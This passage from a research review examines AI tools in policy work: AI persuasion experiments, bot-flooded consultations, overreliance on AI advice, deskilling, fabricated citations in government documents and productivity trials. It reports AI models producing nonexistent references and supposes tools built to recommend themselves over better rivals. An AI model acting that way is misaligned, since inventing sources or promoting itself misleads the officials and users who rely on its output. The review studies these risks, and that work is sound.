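| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The elite debaters had chosen the topics themselves and had about eight hours of paid research time. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place.

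In another experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 increased the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was wrong.

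Policy analysts want tools that quickly find and present many relevant facts, but the same ability persuades people whether or not the facts are right. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) describes DeepDebater, which builds policy arguments with supporting evidence and is free for anyone to run. An official could use it to find objections to a proposal, but a lobbyist could also use it to defend a bad one.

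Most of the effect on attitudes wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were also paid volunteers, and a political campaign would struggle to get most voters to chat for 14 minutes. The experiments are strong evidence that AI can win an argument by text, but much weaker evidence that it could swing an election. A short-lived effect could still matter if someone is about to vote or sign something.

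It is less clear who would gain power. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the advantage could go to whoever can afford the best systems. If everyone has them, it could go to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities compete with richer rivals. Forethought acknowledges a similar danger in some of the tools it recommends. Better coordination could help a small group take and keep power, and tools for making binding commitments could make extortion easier by making threats credible.

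### Flooding public consultations

Cheap text can also overwhelm an institution without persuading anyone. The effort of writing used to limit how many letters and comments officials received. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists letters and comments among 50 examples of such barriers. At GPT-6 Luna's list price, 100,000 different responses of 300 tokens each would cost about $15 to write. If officials spent 19 seconds on each, the median time for a check in the disability benefits trial of Consult, they would need about 530 hours.

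A 2023 British consultation on smoking and vaping shows how much bots could distort the results. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), which summarises research by Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, reports that the health department classified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as coming from bots. Almost all of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes, while four out of five genuine respondents supported them. If every genuine respondent answered that question, counting the bots would have cut apparent support from 80% to about 19%.

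Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports that the suspicious consultation responses contained only multiple-choice answers, and that all but two of them answered just three questions. A simple script could have sent them, although news reports attributed them to AI bots. Maani and Gilmore couldn't identify the sender or independently check the department's classification. The campaign also failed. The department excluded the responses, and the ban on single-use vapes took effect in June 2025, as Lomngam, Hiscock and colleagues note in *The tobacco industry at the health–environment nexus*.

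In the United States, inflating a comment count took even less effort. The federal comment website used to ask how many people each attached file represented, and added whatever number the sender entered to the total. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on one proposal, whose total jumped from 310 to more than a million by the next day. The agency that runs the site removed the question in September 2026.

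There is some evidence of flooding with AI-written text, but it is mostly anecdotal. Kommersant's 2026 account of a *Guardian* report quotes a senior caseworker for Britain's Labour Party, who estimated that AI had helped write half of the emails the party's caseworkers receive and said this had made them harder to process. Researchers have started calling the problem "agentic flooding". But many of those emails may come from people with real complaints who would have struggled to write a letter on their own. Génération Sans Tabac's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* makes a more serious accusation, but the organisation campaigns against the tobacco industry, and its claim needs independent confirmation.

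These reports and the complaints about badly drafted bills in Congress make it plausible that easily produced text is already taking up public bodies' time. None of the documented cases shows that AI-written responses changed a policy.

### Whether defenders should abstain

A common reply to both worries is that harmful uses will come anyway, so people who want to prevent harm gain nothing by avoiding the tools. Forethought similarly argues that a technology advances as soon as anyone makes the breakthrough, so if one developer holds back, another may take its place. Slowing a technology usually requires wide agreement, whereas anyone can speed up a useful application without permission.

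The reply is convincing when the choice is whether to use tools that already exist. In the earlier example, suppose AI companies double the pace of capabilities research whatever safety researchers do, so the danger arrives in three years. If safety researchers abstain, their work takes eight years and finishes five years late. If they use the same tools and double their own pace, it finishes one year late. To finish in time, they would have to work more than 2.7 times as fast, or double their pace while something held the capabilities speed-up below 1.5 times.

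The reply is weaker when someone builds a new research agent or publishes a dataset that also helps capabilities researchers. If a company would have built the same thing two months later, releasing it does little harm, but it also speeds up safety research by only two months. If nobody else would have built it for two years, both the benefit and the harm could be large. Supporters have to use the same estimate of how soon others would have built it when they weigh the benefit and the harm.

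The claim that nobody can slow AI down is also doubtful. In August 2026, OpenAI found early signs that its Astra model might have dangerous hacking abilities and restricted where researchers could run it. OpenAI reports that the computing power for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% the following week, but that increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. This supports Forethought's point that restricted effort moves elsewhere, but the shift away from the model that had caused the concern may still have gained some time. After the July incident, OpenAI had also paused this kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and mandatory safety rules.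 The pace of capabilities research is partly a choice, though safety researchers outside the companies can't make that choice alone.

Copying the attacker's tools may not be the best defence against misuse. In the best-documented cases, officials dealt with floods of responses by discarding suspicious ones or changing a form. US law also offers some protection, because it doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive (Marcum and Paine, 2026, *How Many Comments is a Lot?*). Agencies look mainly at the distinct arguments, so a million copies of one comment are fairly harmless, but a thousand plausible and slightly different arguments could still take a long time to answer. AI could help officials group and compare those arguments, but a tool like Consult would count fake responses along with real ones unless someone removed the fake ones first.

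Persuasion is harder to defend against. If both sides of a debate used the same AI, voters would hear more claims from each side and be no better at telling which were true. The fact-checking tools that Forethought wants to speed up might help, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether people with such a tool are harder to mislead.

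## Trusting the tools too much

The fourth premise is that users trust the tools to the right degree. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Each answer from a tool can lead to one of four outcomes:

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
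| Tool is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

An official who copies a nonexistent study from a chatbot into a briefing is overrelying on it, while one who ignores its correct warning about a bill's wording is underrelying on it. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) points out that underreliance can be just as harmful, and that some people hesitate to accept predictions from models that are far more accurate than humans. Experiments usually count any acceptance of a wrong answer as overreliance, even when the user could not have known better.

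A single score for all four outcomes can be misleading. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI system gave correct advice 75% of the time. Participants responded appropriately in 61.8% of cases when they saw only its overall advice, and in 66.9% when they also saw explanations and a more detailed breakdown. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would have scored 75%. It is therefore better to report responses to right and wrong answers separately.

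Accepting one wrong answer is different from losing a skill or becoming dependent on a supplier. The official whose briefing cited a nonexistent study can correct the briefing. But if the official's whole team stops reviewing evidence unaided, after a few years there may be nobody on the team who can spot such a mistake. And if the team has built its work around one company's product, it may have to accept whatever changes the company makes, even if everyone has kept their skills.

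### How often people accept wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied this with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants worked alone, and others could consult a chatbot that the researchers had secretly programmed to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one.

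In the first experiment, participants who opened the chat followed correct advice more than 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80% of the time, Shaw told PsyPost. They solved 71% of the puzzles when the chatbot was correct and 31% when it was wrong, compared with 46% for people working alone. Having the chatbot also made them more confident, although about half its answers were wrong.

On these figures, a chatbot would raise average accuracy if it was right more than 37.5% of the time, since (0.375 × 71%) + (0.625 × 31%) = 46%. Current tools easily exceed that on many tasks. An organisation that adopts one could make fewer mistakes overall while becoming more confident in the ones that remain. That would be worthwhile for sorting consultation responses, but not for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

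Expertise offers some protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 medical review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
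|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got over half of the cases wrong. The exact figures are unlikely to apply to policy analysts, who can look up a claim's source, but the general pattern may well apply because analysts also see a plausible answer before forming their own view.

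In a trial at the University of Minnesota, about 100 law students wrote a legal memo in stages and then revised it with AI. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that weaker drafts often improved, while some of the stronger ones got worse. Accepting a change is riskier for a student whose draft is already good.

### Whether explanations and warnings help

Having the tool explain its answer can reduce overreliance, but it doesn't always. According to *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), explanations reduce blind acceptance only if they make checking the advice easier or more worthwhile than trusting it. A fluent argument for a wrong answer doesn't do that. The medical review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently help and sometimes increase trust in incorrect recommendations.

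Showing people the evidence without the conclusion seems to work better. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims with help from an AI assistant, in cases where the assistant's confidence was low. Forms of help that increased accuracy when the assistant was right tended to reduce it when the assistant was wrong. The exception was showing only the evidence the assistant had found, alongside search results. This increased accuracy when the assistant's hidden verdict was right and didn't reduce it when the verdict was wrong, perhaps because the evidence was still useful when the assistant had drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

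Hiding the model's answer can also remove the benefit. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) compared two kinds of help on 122 questions. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. Breaking the question into smaller ones, without showing the model's answers, avoided this asymmetry. But on questions the model got right, people given the smaller questions scored 25.1 points lower than those shown the two answers, and so below people with no help.

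Some designers interrupt users with prompts intended to make them think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several such prompts on people reviewing AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained errors. People given an "assumptions" prompt missed the fewest errors, and those given a "what if" prompt missed the most. This was the only statistically significant difference between the groups. It suggests that the wording of a prompt matters and that a badly chosen one may be useless. Plain warnings have even less support. In an experiment with legal advice from chatbots, stronger warnings had modest effects that might have been due to chance.

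Shaw and Nave had more success with incentives. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) reports that participants were far more likely to overrule wrong advice when they were rewarded for accuracy and found out immediately whether each answer was right. Policy analysts rarely get such quick feedback.

### Losing the ability to check

Frequent use of AI could also make people worse at the work, and so worse at noticing a tool's mistakes. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave people a series of fraction problems, let half of them use GPT-5, and then took it away without warning for the last three problems. In the larger of two experiments, people who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the others. Those who had mostly asked the AI for answers solved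 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. But people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have differed in other ways. Nobody was paid for correct answers, and part of the drop may reflect lost motivation after about ten minutes of easy answers.

A trial by Anthropic is closer to alignment research, which involves a lot of programming. In it, 52 mostly junior software engineers had 35 minutes to complete tasks with an unfamiliar programming library, then took a quiz without AI. Engineers who had used an AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the rest (Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*). Those who asked the assistant conceptual questions scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40% (InfoQ, 2026). The assistant didn't make the engineers significantly faster.

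Other trials found benefits. The Minnesota law students who had used AI to summarise their legal sources later wrote a better analysis without it, though this may be because they started with better notes rather than because their skills had improved. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who studied with AI did better on a test taken without it, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews this research and finds effects on unaided ability that range from clearly harmful to clearly helpful. Fan thinks the difference may depend on how much of the thinking people do themselves, but says the evidence hasn't yet established this. Fan also concludes that the research doesn't justify any claim about the population as a whole, because the experiments are small and large-scale data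 on AI use don't record what people have learned.

Some of the few measurements from real work come from doctors. A Polish study found that experienced doctors became worse at finding growths during unaided colonoscopies after their clinics introduced AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such decline in Norway, where 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of patients before the period and 27.2% after it. The rate for inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, which was not a statistically significant rise.

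The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss of skill may therefore fade once people practise without the tool. But less experienced doctors would normally improve over such a long study, which could hide a small loss.

These studies apply only partly to policy and research work. They make it plausible that people pay less attention when a machine is also being used, but spotting a growth on a screen is a quick visual task that a doctor repeats thousands of times. An analyst might judge the strength of an argument only a few times a month, with little feedback, so any loss could be slower to appear and harder to measure. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) argues that new researchers are especially vulnerable because they may still be learning what they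 need to know to recognise a bad answer. The essay also describes how a researcher might suggest a tentative idea, have a model elaborate on it, and then build on the result as if it were established.

### Chatbots in Congress

In August 2026, the Washington Post reported on the US Congress's use of chatbots, in an article that The Philadelphia Inquirer ran as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. It begins with an amendment to the annual defence bill from Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican. The first line of the summary her office filed contained a timestamp and the words "Claude responded:". A staffer had pasted in a chatbot's answer, and apparently nobody read even the first line before it entered the public record. Luna was untroubled and said that most staff use such tools.

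She had broken no rule. The House forbids staff to give chatbots sensitive information, make deepfakes, or use AI to make personnel decisions or finalise legislation. In theory, anyone who breaks these rules could lose access, be fired or go to prison. But the Post interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and staffers, and none knew of anyone who had been formally disciplined. Most didn't know the rules, and a former senior House staffer called his office's approach "a free-for-all". Enforcement depends largely on staff reporting their colleagues or themselves.

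*Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of several countries, found a similar gap among frontline public employees, who use AI at least as much as their colleagues but know less about the rules. It recommends putting guidance into training and into the tools, because publishing it isn't enough.

The Post's reporting is good evidence of weak controls, but it can't show how often Congress acts on a chatbot's mistakes. It also gives an example of dependence. One aide uploaded years of contacts and text messages to a personal Claude account, which now keeps a record of every reporter he has dealt with. If he left, or Anthropic changed its terms, the office, which never controlled that record, could lose it.

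### Invented references in South Africa

The best-documented case of overreliance in government comes from South Africa. Its cabinet approved a draft national AI policy in March 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. The news outlet News24 then discovered that several academic journals in the draft's reference list did not exist, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). At least six of the 67 sources were made up.

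The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft AI policy on 26 April. In a statement quoted by SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the policy's credibility. He thought the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated citations without checking them. Scroll.in calls it the first time a government has withdrawn a document over AI hallucinations.

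The Next Web notes that the draft went through civil servants, outside specialists and then the cabinet without anyone checking the references. Each group may have assumed that another had checked them. "We didn't interrogate the bibliography," Malatsi said in September (Whitehead, 2026). By then the new draft had been delayed until March 2027. In late November, TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reported that the officials rewriting it had told members of parliament they had no mandate to brief them.

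A small check would probably have prevented all this. If six of 67 references are false, a random sample of ten has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 20 has an 89% chance. Looking up 20 references at five minutes each takes less than two hours. This would catch invented sources but not real ones that don't support the text, which take longer to check.

Other governments have made similar mistakes. CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* describes a report by the European Union's cybersecurity agency with 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492, and a US report on children's health that cited nonexistent studies. Outsiders found the South African and European errors by reading the published documents. Outsiders don't read internal memos, so the known cases are weak evidence of how often such errors occur.

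### How early tools keep people's trust

Mistakes like these can ruin a tool's reputation, but subtler flaws may not. Forethought describes a danger it calls trust lock-in. People adopt tools they trust, and they also come to trust tools that many others have adopted. If an early tool doesn't deserve that trust, this cycle can keep it in use after better ones arrive. Somebody with an agenda might build such a tool deliberately, but Forethought thinks it more likely that a mediocre product would arrive first, and that its maker would have a commercial reason to let it recommend itself over rivals. The danger is separate from epistemic misalignment, since a tool can keep undeserved trust without steering anyone's thinking in a particular direction.

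An office could lock itself into its old tool by using it as the standard for new ones. Suppose the old tool answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a new one answers 90% correctly, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which is (0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 74% of the time. An official who checked new tools against the old tool's recorded answers would conclude that the better tool was wrong about a quarter of the time and that a copy of the old tool was always right.

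Forethought offers no example of trust lock-in with an AI tool, so the idea remains a plausible forecast. It recommends making tools whose workings outsiders can inspect and having independent organisations evaluate them. It doesn't recommend holding back early tools, because some product will come first anyway, and the result could be worse if the people most worried about misplaced trust let others get there first.

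### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Fourie and colleagues propose five safeguards for policymakers, which they call the CRAFT principles:

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Control | Choose the model and its uses deliberately, and stay able to do the work without it |
| Rigour | Treat output as unverified until someone has checked it against original sources |
| Accountability | Name a person who answers for each decision the model contributed to |
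| Fairness | Look for groups and views the model has left out or misrepresented |
| Transparency | Disclose how the model was used, in more detail if it shaped the substance |

Fourie and colleagues don't test whether following the principles reduces errors. Evidence from other work is strongest for rigour. The fact-checking experiment suggests that people do better when they can see the evidence, and a tool that works from real sources can leave them fewer errors to correct. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, law students completed six tasks with a tool that searched legal sources, with OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, or without AI. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that work done with the source-based tool contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones.

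Naming a responsible person may achieve little unless that person has time to check the AI's work. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people to evaluate legal decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. People considered the algorithm less fair than the human, but adding a human reviewer removed that difference, even when the reviewer barely examined the recommendation. A reviewer's approval can therefore reassure the public without improving the decision. Shaw and Nave's results suggest that making reviewers responsible would work better if they also learned which errors they had missed. For example, a colleague could plant errors and then reveal which ones the reviewer missed.

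Disclosure can help readers find mistakes, but it doesn't correct them. Fourie and colleagues follow their own advice by stating that a language model drafted their summary table and that they verified all the facts. Audits might enforce the other principles. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office has banned AI-written final products, requires training, and holds unannounced spot checks, but nobody has published results showing whether this works.

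The evidence for training is stronger. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to receive an AI assistant and training in how to use it, the assistant and a general course on technology and law, or the general course alone. Judges trained to use the assistant used it about four times as much as those who received it with the general course. They also used it more for improving and summarising text, and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers are harder to check. Appeals fell slightly in districts with more of the trained judges. Appeals are an imperfect measure of quality, and the researchers had built the assistant they were testing, but the trial suggests that training can reduce both overreliance and underreliance by directing people to tasks where trust is safer.

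### People trust human analysts too much as well

Defenders of the tools can fairly reply that human analysts also make mistakes and that their clients often don't check the work. Fortune (2025) reports that the consulting firm Deloitte used AI in a $290,000 report for the Australian government. The report cited nonexistent papers and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The government published it, and an outside researcher found the errors. The case involved too much trust in a respected firm as much as too much trust in AI.

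Trained professionals also make errors when they work without AI tools. Thomson Reuters cites a study in which irrelevant details, such as how a question was framed, influenced the decisions of 167 US federal magistrate judges. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), GPT-5 reached the legally correct result in every case of an experiment in which human judges had done so 52% of the time. By that measure, a judge who overruled GPT-5 would usually have relied on it too little. However, the experiment had a known right answer, and some judges may have departed from the law because they thought the legally correct result was unjust.

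There is good reason to compare a tool's error rate with that of the people it would replace or assist, not with perfection. But people working separately are less likely to all miss the same problem than people relying on the same tool. Suppose three departments each review a proposal, and each reviewer independently has a 20% chance of missing a serious flaw. The chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If all three instead rely on the same AI tool, which misses such flaws 5% of the time, the chance that nobody notices is 5%. Each department has a better reviewer than before, but the government as a whole is about six times as likely to miss the flaw. If one department also reviewed the proposal without AI, before seeing the tool's answer, that chance would fall to 1%.

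## Whether better analysis leads to better decisions

The fifth premise is that people make better decisions because they have the analysis. Few studies measure this directly. Most measure the time people save, the quality of their work or the accuracy of their forecasts, and each of these can improve while the decisions stay the same.

A reasoning tool can make analysis faster or better without improving the decision or its outcome. Suppose a foundation can fund one of two projects, and an officer uses the tool to write a memo for its board. The officer might finish in one day instead of three, but write a memo that is no better. The memo might cover more studies and explain them more clearly, but the officer might still misjudge a project's chance of success because none of the studies tested its approach. The officer might correct the forecast for one project from 60% to the true figure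 of 75%, but the board would choose that project either way if the other had only a 30% chance. Finally, the board might switch to the project with the better chance and see it fail anyway.

A bakery business used AI to help forecast the next day's sales. According to *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), the forecasts became more accurate and the bakery wasted less, but it also sold less. This may be because a shop that bakes only what it expects to sell will run out on busy days.

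### What a decision gains from analysis

The decision value of an analysis is the difference between two expected outcomes:

decision value = expected outcome with the analysis − expected outcome without it

Suppose one of the foundation's projects will produce $1 million in benefits and the other will produce nothing. If the board tosses a coin, the expected benefit is $500,000. If it follows a tool that is right 70% of the time, the expected benefit is $700,000, so the tool adds $200,000.

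The tool adds nothing if the board would have made the same choice without it. This can happen even when the tool's answer differs from the board's. Suppose the board's own judgement is right 80% of the time, the tool is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The board is right and the tool wrong in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of cases, and the reverse is true in 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%. The board is therefore right in 63% of the cases where their answers differ, and should keep its own choice in all of them. If it deferred to the tool, it would lose an average of $100,000 per decision.

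The same tool becomes useful if the board knows when it is unsure. Suppose the board is right 95% of the time on half its decisions and 60% of the time on the other half, and can tell which are which. If it follows the tool only on the uncertain half, its success rate there rises from 60% to 70%. Its overall success rate then rises by five percentage points, which is worth an average of $50,000 per decision.

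The gain also depends on how much the options differ in value. If the projects would produce $1 million and $950,000, a tool that picks the better one 70% of the time is worth only $10,000 more on average than a coin toss. A team with limited time for checking should therefore spend it on choices where the team is unsure and the options differ greatly in value.

### Why it is hard to prove that a tool helps

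Suppose a tool raises the share of good decisions from 50% to 55%. To detect the improvement, researchers could compare decisions made with the tool and without it. The number of decisions they need in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of good decisions without and with the tool. The 1.96 limits the chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does.

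| Good decisions without the tool | Good decisions with the tool | Decisions needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | about 1,560 |
| 50% | 60% | about 385 |
| 50% | 70% | about 90 |

A department that makes 20 comparable decisions a year would need 156 years to detect the five-point improvement. In the foundation's case, that improvement is worth $50,000 per decision, so a tool can be very valuable long before anyone can prove that it improves decisions.

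Researchers also have to find out which decisions were good. Outcomes may take years to appear, and they depend partly on luck. If good decisions turn out well 60% of the time and bad ones 40% of the time, five more good decisions in every hundred lead to only one more good outcome. Detecting that difference would take about 39,000 decisions in each of the two groups being compared. A large one-off decision, such as whether to sign a treaty, has no second group to compare it with.

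Comparing people who use a tool with people who don't is easier, but it can be very misleading because people choose whether to use the tool. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial that shows how large this bias can be. The researchers followed 248 social scientists who already used coding agents and recruited 960 who didn't. They gave a random 400 of the non-users two months of free access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The table shows the results as reported in Faisal's *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (2026).

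| | Early adopters | Scientists given access at random |
|---|---|---|
| Projects started | 24% more | 14% more |
| Papers | 27% more | 3.5% more (could be anything from 6.4% fewer to 14.5% more) |
| Quality of papers | 0.28 standard deviations higher | No difference |

The early adopters were probably more productive already, so someone who looked only at them might have mistakenly concluded that the agent increased the number of papers by a quarter.

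The agent may still help researchers finish papers, since six months is a short time in academic publishing. Free access also increased the use of AI for data analysis only moderately, to 42% compared with 35% in the control group. Regular use of coding agents among the social scientists surveyed doubled between March and October, so some of the control group had probably started using them too. Using an agent may therefore have a larger effect than being offered one.

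### Feeling faster and being faster

Self-reports are unreliable even about something as simple as time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task. Because they listed the tasks first, they couldn't appear more productive just by splitting the work into smaller pieces.

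Tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of almost 40%.

The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are long out of date, and they knew their projects unusually well, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current tools. Still, an analyst who feels more productive with a new model could be mistaken, as the programmers were.

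In August 2025, METR began repeating the trial with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced task times by 18% for the original group and 4% for the new one, but both results were compatible with no effect. More programmers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants also said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many of the cases where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true saving was probably larger.

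METR's November 2026 pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI and randomly choosing the model. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot measures the benefit of a newer model over an older one, on a task that a program can score.

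When AI makes people faster, the value of their work can rise by less than their speed, because they start doing things that weren't worth doing before. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but adds little to the project. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, the typical respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. These are self-reports, and METR suspects the largest are too high. It could inspect the public work of two people who claimed at least a tenfold increase in value, and concluded that both had overstated it.

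In an analysis of seven of its technical staff, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Code sped up the tasks they used it for by a factor of 1.5 to 13. The researcher who did the analysis treats these figures as a rough upper limit on how much more productive the staff became.

### People and AI working together

Many more experiments have measured the quality of people's work with AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 of them. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI.

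Both reviews use a measure called Hedges' *g*, which makes different tests comparable:

*g* = (average score with AI − average score of the comparison group) / standard deviation of the scores

The full formula also corrects for small samples. The reviews first compare people using AI with people working alone, and then with whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

| | 2024 review | 2026 review |
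|---|---|---|
| Results combined | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of +0.53 means that the average person with AI does better than about 70% of people without it. A *g* of −0.35 means that the average result from a person and AI working together beats only about 36% of the results from whichever of the two was better alone. The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also tested the AI by itself.

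Whether combining a person with AI helps depends on which of them is better at the task. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 review, the combination beat the better of the two by 0.46 when the person was better and fell short by 0.54 when the AI was better. People seem able to pick out the useful contributions of a weaker AI, but they often overrule a stronger one when they shouldn't. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses in that review came from tasks where people had to make a decision, and that people creating content with AI tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone.

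In the newer review, people and AI did better together when each handled different parts of a task. People also improved more when the AI explained its answers, although the experiments on overreliance found no consistent benefit from explanations. These patterns don't establish causes, since experiments that differ in one respect usually differ in others.

AI agents carried out most of the 2026 review. They examined 15,495 records, chose 420 papers and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. Those checks were too few to rule out frequent mistakes, but it is reassuring that the review closely matches the older one, which covered almost entirely different studies.

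A policy team should therefore test the tool alone, the team alone, and the two together. If the tool sorts consultation responses best by itself, the team's corrections may be making the results worse. A department may still want an official to make the final decision, so that someone is accountable for it, but the test would show how much accuracy is lost by doing so.

### Helping people to forecast

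Forecasting trials come closer to policy work. For *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked 991 people in November 2023 to forecast six figures for the end of the year, including the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December. One group had an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo that was told to follow good forecasting practice. Another had the same model, but told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar things had happened. The control group had an older, weaker model that wouldn't make forecasts.

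People's errors were 24% smaller with the good assistant and 28% smaller with the deliberately bad one than in the control group. The difference between the two assistants was not statistically significant. A question about Bitcoin strongly affected the result, and without it the improvements were 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the bad one.

*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that the trial can't show why even a bad assistant helped. Perhaps any rough figure is useful to people who have no idea how large a quantity is, such as the number of commercial flights in the air worldwide. Participants may also have ignored the assistant's worst answers. When the researchers asked it directly about migrant arrivals, its forecast was almost six times the true number, yet the people using it did no worse on that question than the control group.

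A smaller, more recent pilot suggests the benefit depends on how people use the tool. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, analysed forecasts by 77 people on questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The table gives their average Brier scores multiplied by 100. Lower scores are better, and someone who always said 50% would score 25.

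| Forecaster | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
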